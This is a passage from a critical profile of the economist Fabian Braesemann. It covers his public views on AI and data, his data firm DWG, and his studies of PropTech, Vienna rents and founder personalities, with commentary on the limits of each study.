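Braesemann also suggested that AI could make technologies rise and fall faster by making it easier to experiment and switch tools. He worried about regions and firms that could not adapt in time. This is a forecast rather than a finding, since the data end in the year ChatGPT came out. He noted that programmers now ask AI tools questions they once posted on Stack Overflow. If that continues, the forum will be much less useful for testing his forecast.

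### His public views on AI and data

In public, Braesemann has mostly treated AI as a faster stage of a change that was already under way. In the January 2025 press release for the freelancer study, he called generative AI "the latest development of that digitalisation process", which he dated from the arrival of computers at work. He noted that new jobs were appearing while demand for writing and translation fell. His reading of the early results is reasonable, but nine months of postings can't show whether AI will follow the course of earlier office technology.

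In 2025 he also wrote about AI and careers for a general audience in *Focus Online*. In October, the German economics journal *Wirtschaftsdienst* published *Resilienz statt Reskilling* ("Resilience instead of reskilling"), an article by Teutloff and Braesemann (2025) on how to respond to AI at work. They wrote that AI is changing, among other things, the balance of power between workers and employers. The title suggests a change of emphasis, because the freelancer study, published that January, had urged governments to set up reskilling programmes.

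His views on data are older and firmer. In his 2022 interview with the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, he called for regulation but said that demonising the use of social data was the wrong approach. He argued that nobody building a house would give up hammers because a hammer can also crack a skull. This is a good argument against a ban, but it is little help in deciding which uses to allow. He also thought the use of such data was unstoppable, and he cited Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns, as a warning of what happens when people stop paying attention to it.

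In a press release of 28 January, Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026, *Beyond the hype*) also warned companies that making AI seem more human could backfire, because users who care about privacy might blame the AI for a breach instead of the company behind it, and lose trust faster. They based the warning on the finding that three of the four types of user had significant privacy concerns but used ChatGPT anyway. Those three groups averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so "significant" is a strong word for their concern. The survey also did not test how people would react to a more human version of ChatGPT.

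## What does he do outside labour research?

Braesemann also studies property markets and start-ups and runs a data science company. As in his labour research, he mostly measures markets with records people leave online. Adverts for flats show what landlords ask for a balcony, much as job postings show what clients want from freelancers. Such records are plentiful, cheap and recent, but they are indirect evidence, because the asking rent may differ from the rent in the contract and a job posting may not lead to a hire.

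Braesemann, Niklas Stoehr and others used links between companies' websites to study how industries were becoming digital, according to his Science of Startups Initiative. With another team, he used restaurant reviews from sites such as Tripadvisor to study gentrification. The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung reports that more entries in foreign languages and the loss of certain kinds of restaurant pointed to changes in local rents and property prices. Braesemann told the foundation that the work had also shown how displacement threatens social peace, but restaurant reviews can hardly show that on their own.

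### DWG, the data company

Braesemann founded DWG with Ole Teutloff and is its managing director. The company applies data science to economic, policy and development problems, mainly for public bodies and international development organisations, according to his profile on The Conversation. His public biographies don't give a founding year, but DWG existed by 2022, when Startupnight listed him as the company's founder.

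The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung names three clients: the International Labour Organization, the German development agency GIZ and a "Think Tank Austria", which is almost certainly Agenda Austria, a free-market think tank in Vienna. The subjects included labour migration, the supply chain law and Vienna's housing market.

The company's work overlaps with his academic work. He gave both Oxford and DWG as affiliations in *The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), an early version of a study of company founders, and in *How have urban housing preferences developed in response to the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Braesemann, Kluge and Lorenz, 2025), a study of rents in Vienna. In the Vienna paper, the three declared that they had received no specific funding and had no competing interests, but in the acknowledgements they describe it as the result of a project that Agenda Austria commissioned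 from DWG. Jan Kluge and Hanno Lorenz both work at Agenda Austria.

A think tank commissioned the work from the lead author's company, which readers would not learn from the funding statement alone. The commission doesn't make the results wrong, and the team published anonymised data so that others could check them.

### Property technology

At the Saïd Business School, Braesemann worked with Andrew Baum, who had written an Oxford report on property technology (PropTech) in 2017. PropTech includes online listing sites, sensors in buildings and software that estimates house values. In *PropTech* (Braesemann and Baum, 2020), they asked whether PropTech firms were turning property into a data-driven market, in which a few companies end up with most of the business.

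They thought this could happen because data helps the biggest firm most. Sellers advertise where the most buyers look, and buyers look where they can find the most homes, so both gather on one website. The website can use data from their searches and adverts to improve its price estimates, which attracts more users. A smaller rival has less data and falls further behind.

To test this, they combined two online directories. Unissu provided details of more than 7,000 PropTech firms, and Crunchbase, a much larger directory of start-ups, provided data on their funding and acquisitions. They then used the lift measure from Braesemann's machine learning study to link technologies that firms tended to use together. The 30 most important technologies fell into six clusters, with data analytics at the centre.

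The number of PropTech (property technology) firms founded each year rose from 60 in 2004 to 661 in 2015. By 2018, average funding was about $10 million per firm, compared with $5.3 million for finance start-ups. Firms in the data analytics cluster attracted the most money. This cluster also had the most acquisitions, with 554 among 1,369 firms, or 0.40 per firm, compared with 0.14 for firms that make digital models of buildings. Braesemann and Baum took this as support for their argument that data gives firms a reason to buy competitors.

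There is little evidence for that last step. Firms that sell tools for business processes, such as chatbots, had 0.30 acquisitions per firm, slightly more than the 0.27 for smart buildings, even though smart buildings produce a lot of data. Acquisitions are also a poor measure of market share, because a company can buy many small firms without dominating a market. The two researchers themselves wrote that property had not yet become a data monopoly. Their results also depend on Unissu's definition of PropTech, which leaves out Airbnb and WeWork.

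Andrew Saull, Baum and Braesemann also studied why commercial property deals take so long. They mainly blamed fragmented information about buildings and suggested that digital "property passports" could help if the industry overcame the barriers to adopting them.

### Rents in Vienna

In the Vienna study, the team examined whether working from home had changed what tenants would pay for. Every night, their software saved new adverts for rental flats in the city from Willhaben, a large Austrian listings website. It collected about 39,800 between April and November 2018 and another 81,900 between November 2021 and June 2022. The team then searched the text for keywords, some suggested by a local estate agent, and recorded whether each advert mentioned any of 41 features, such as a terrace or underfloor heating.

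They analysed the adverts with a hedonic price model, which treats a flat's rent as the combined price of its features. If two flats are alike in size, district and everything else the model includes, but one has a balcony and a higher rent, the model attributes the difference to the balcony. The team estimated these premiums separately for the two periods and compared them.

Average asking rents rose by 9.2 per cent. The estimated premium for an extra room almost doubled, and premiums for outdoor space and for more than one toilet also rose. The premium for mentioning public transport went from positive to negative. Braesemann and colleagues concluded that tenants now cared more about space to work at home and less about getting to the office.

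The transport result is the hardest to interpret. Vienna has good public transport almost everywhere, so a flat can be next to an underground station without the advert mentioning it. The model measures what landlords choose to write as well as what flats are like, and those choices can change. The share of adverts that mentioned parking or other private transport features rose from one in six to more than half, partly because of new buildings.

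New buildings may also explain much of the difference between districts. Rents rose by more than 15 per cent on average in the outer districts, where most of the new homes are, and by about the city average in the historic centre. They rose by only 3.2 per cent in the 13th, 18th and 19th districts, which are further out but have many old buildings. These districts are among the greenest in Vienna, so rents there should have risen faster if the pandemic had mainly made people want greenery. Rent control covers most older flats, so slow rent growth in the older districts is weak evidence that tenants had lost interest in them.

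The team acknowledged that the design could not show causes, that social housing was mostly missing, and that low interest rates, construction and energy prices could have affected rents. Braesemann (2026) has since put the result more strongly in *Redefining urban resilience*, a policy brief for the European finance and economics network SUERF, which described a "structural decoupling" of housing value from centrality. That goes too far, because the historic centre was already the most expensive district in 2018 and its rents kept pace with the city average.

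In *How can we solve the housing crisis with better data?* (Braesemann, 2025), he also urged local governments to learn to use housing data and to support social housing and building cooperatives. He opposed rent caps, arguing that they make prices less informative, and preferred fixed subsidies for poorer households. Economists often make this argument, but the Vienna study did not test rent caps or subsidies, so it provides no evidence for preferring one to the other.

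The Complexity Science Hub's *Vienna's Housing Market* describes the study as involving the Hub. The Hub seems to have taken part through Braesemann's role there, since the paper does not list it among the authors' affiliations.

### The personalities of company founders

Braesemann's best-known work outside labour research is probably *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), published in *Scientific Reports*. He, Fabian Stephany and their co-authors studied whether founders' personalities, and the mix of personalities in a founding team, are related to a company's success.

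The team estimated founders' personalities from their Twitter posts, without giving them a personality test. It found 32,732 people who called themselves founders on Crunchbase and had written enough on Twitter for the analysis, and ran their posts through IBM Watson Personality Insights, a commercial service that estimates personality from word choice. The service scored them on the Big Five, a standard model of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability), and on 30 narrower facets of those traits.

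The team's main analysis covered 25,214 founders of 21,187 companies. They counted a company as successful if it had bought another firm, been bought by one, or listed its shares on a stock exchange. By that definition, 3,442 companies, or about 16 per cent, succeeded.

They first tested whether personality scores alone could separate founders from employees. Their model correctly identified 77 per cent of founders and 88 per cent of employees. Founders stood out most for adventurousness, low modesty and high activity. But the employees came from the 112 occupations least likely to produce founders, such as cashiers and zoologists, which made the task easier. The model may also have picked up how people in business write on Twitter, where many founders promote their companies.

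The team then sorted founders into six types, which they called Fighters, Operators, Accomplishers, Leaders, Engineers and Developers. Companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one. Companies with one of three combinations of types, such as a Leader with two Developers, were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with other combinations.

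These combinations probably rest on few companies. The sample has only about 1.2 founders per company, so three-founder teams must be a small minority, and six types can form 56 different teams of three. Another comparison used the highest score in each team for each trait, and these scores were higher in successful companies. But larger teams tend to have higher top scores because they have more members, even if personality makes no difference. The main model accounted for the number of founders, but this comparison did not.

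A correlation between personality and success also cannot show which came first. McCarthy and colleagues argued that personality must influence success because it changes little in adulthood. But they measured language, and they cited research showing that business failure can change how entrepreneurs write online. A founder whose company has just sold for millions may well sound more outgoing than before. They suggested future research could follow founders' language through funding rounds and sales, which would be a much better test.

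The correlation also can't show that choosing different co-founders would help. Founders with wealthy families or good contacts may write more confidently and find buyers more easily. Investors may prefer outgoing people, in which case personality would help a founder raise money without improving the company. The team acknowledged that failed companies are also more likely to be missing from Crunchbase.

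Despite this, they wrote that personality is "both a predictor and driver" of success. In UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023), McCarthy called the traits "critical to elevating the chances of success". *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* is more cautious. It puts the differences that earlier studies usually found for broad personality traits at about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. That paper aimed to promote a narrower scale, which gave its writers some reason to stress the weakness of broad traits.

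The published article left out the link to its code and data, which *Author Correction* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2024) added. Others can now check the main calculations, although the released data are anonymised.

### The Science of Startups Initiative

The founder study led to a larger project, the Science of Startups Initiative, with Braesemann as principal investigator and McCarthy as co-principal investigator. It launched on 28 May 2024 at Rhodes House in Oxford, to an audience of founders, investors and academics. McCarthy's keynote was about the founder study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Oxford Science of Startups Initiative Launch Event* (2024). The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung supports the project through the programme on AI and work, and Crunchbase supplies data.

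The team originally wanted to find out what makes start-ups succeed, focusing on founders' experience, past failures and personalities. It also wanted to know how the mix of personalities affects investors' decisions, and hoped the answers would help founders, investors and policymakers, according to its University of Oxford page.

By 2026 the Science of Startups Initiative had broader aims. It describes its subject as creative destruction, and studies how start-ups turn new technologies into products and how those products change work. The *Our research areas* page on its website includes new tasks and job profiles, and how workers move into them. This makes the project much closer to Braesemann's labour research than a study of founders' tweets would suggest.

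He also organises workshops with research institutes, start-up incubators and university innovation offices. The workshops teach students how to turn research into companies, and he hopes they will lead to more spin-outs from economics and the social sciences, according to the Complexity Science Hub. The Hub does not report how many companies have come out of them. He has also discussed the findings in The OII Podcast's *The science behind successful start-ups, with Fabian Braesemann and Paul McCarthy* and, according to the Jacques Delors Centre, at an entrepreneurship evening at Berlin's Hertie School.

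The project's publication lists make its research output look larger than it is. Most of the 13 papers under technologies and labour markets came out before the project launched, some of them years earlier. The three recent ones are the 2025 freelancer study, the work on programming technologies and the survey of ChatGPT users, none of which is about start-up companies.
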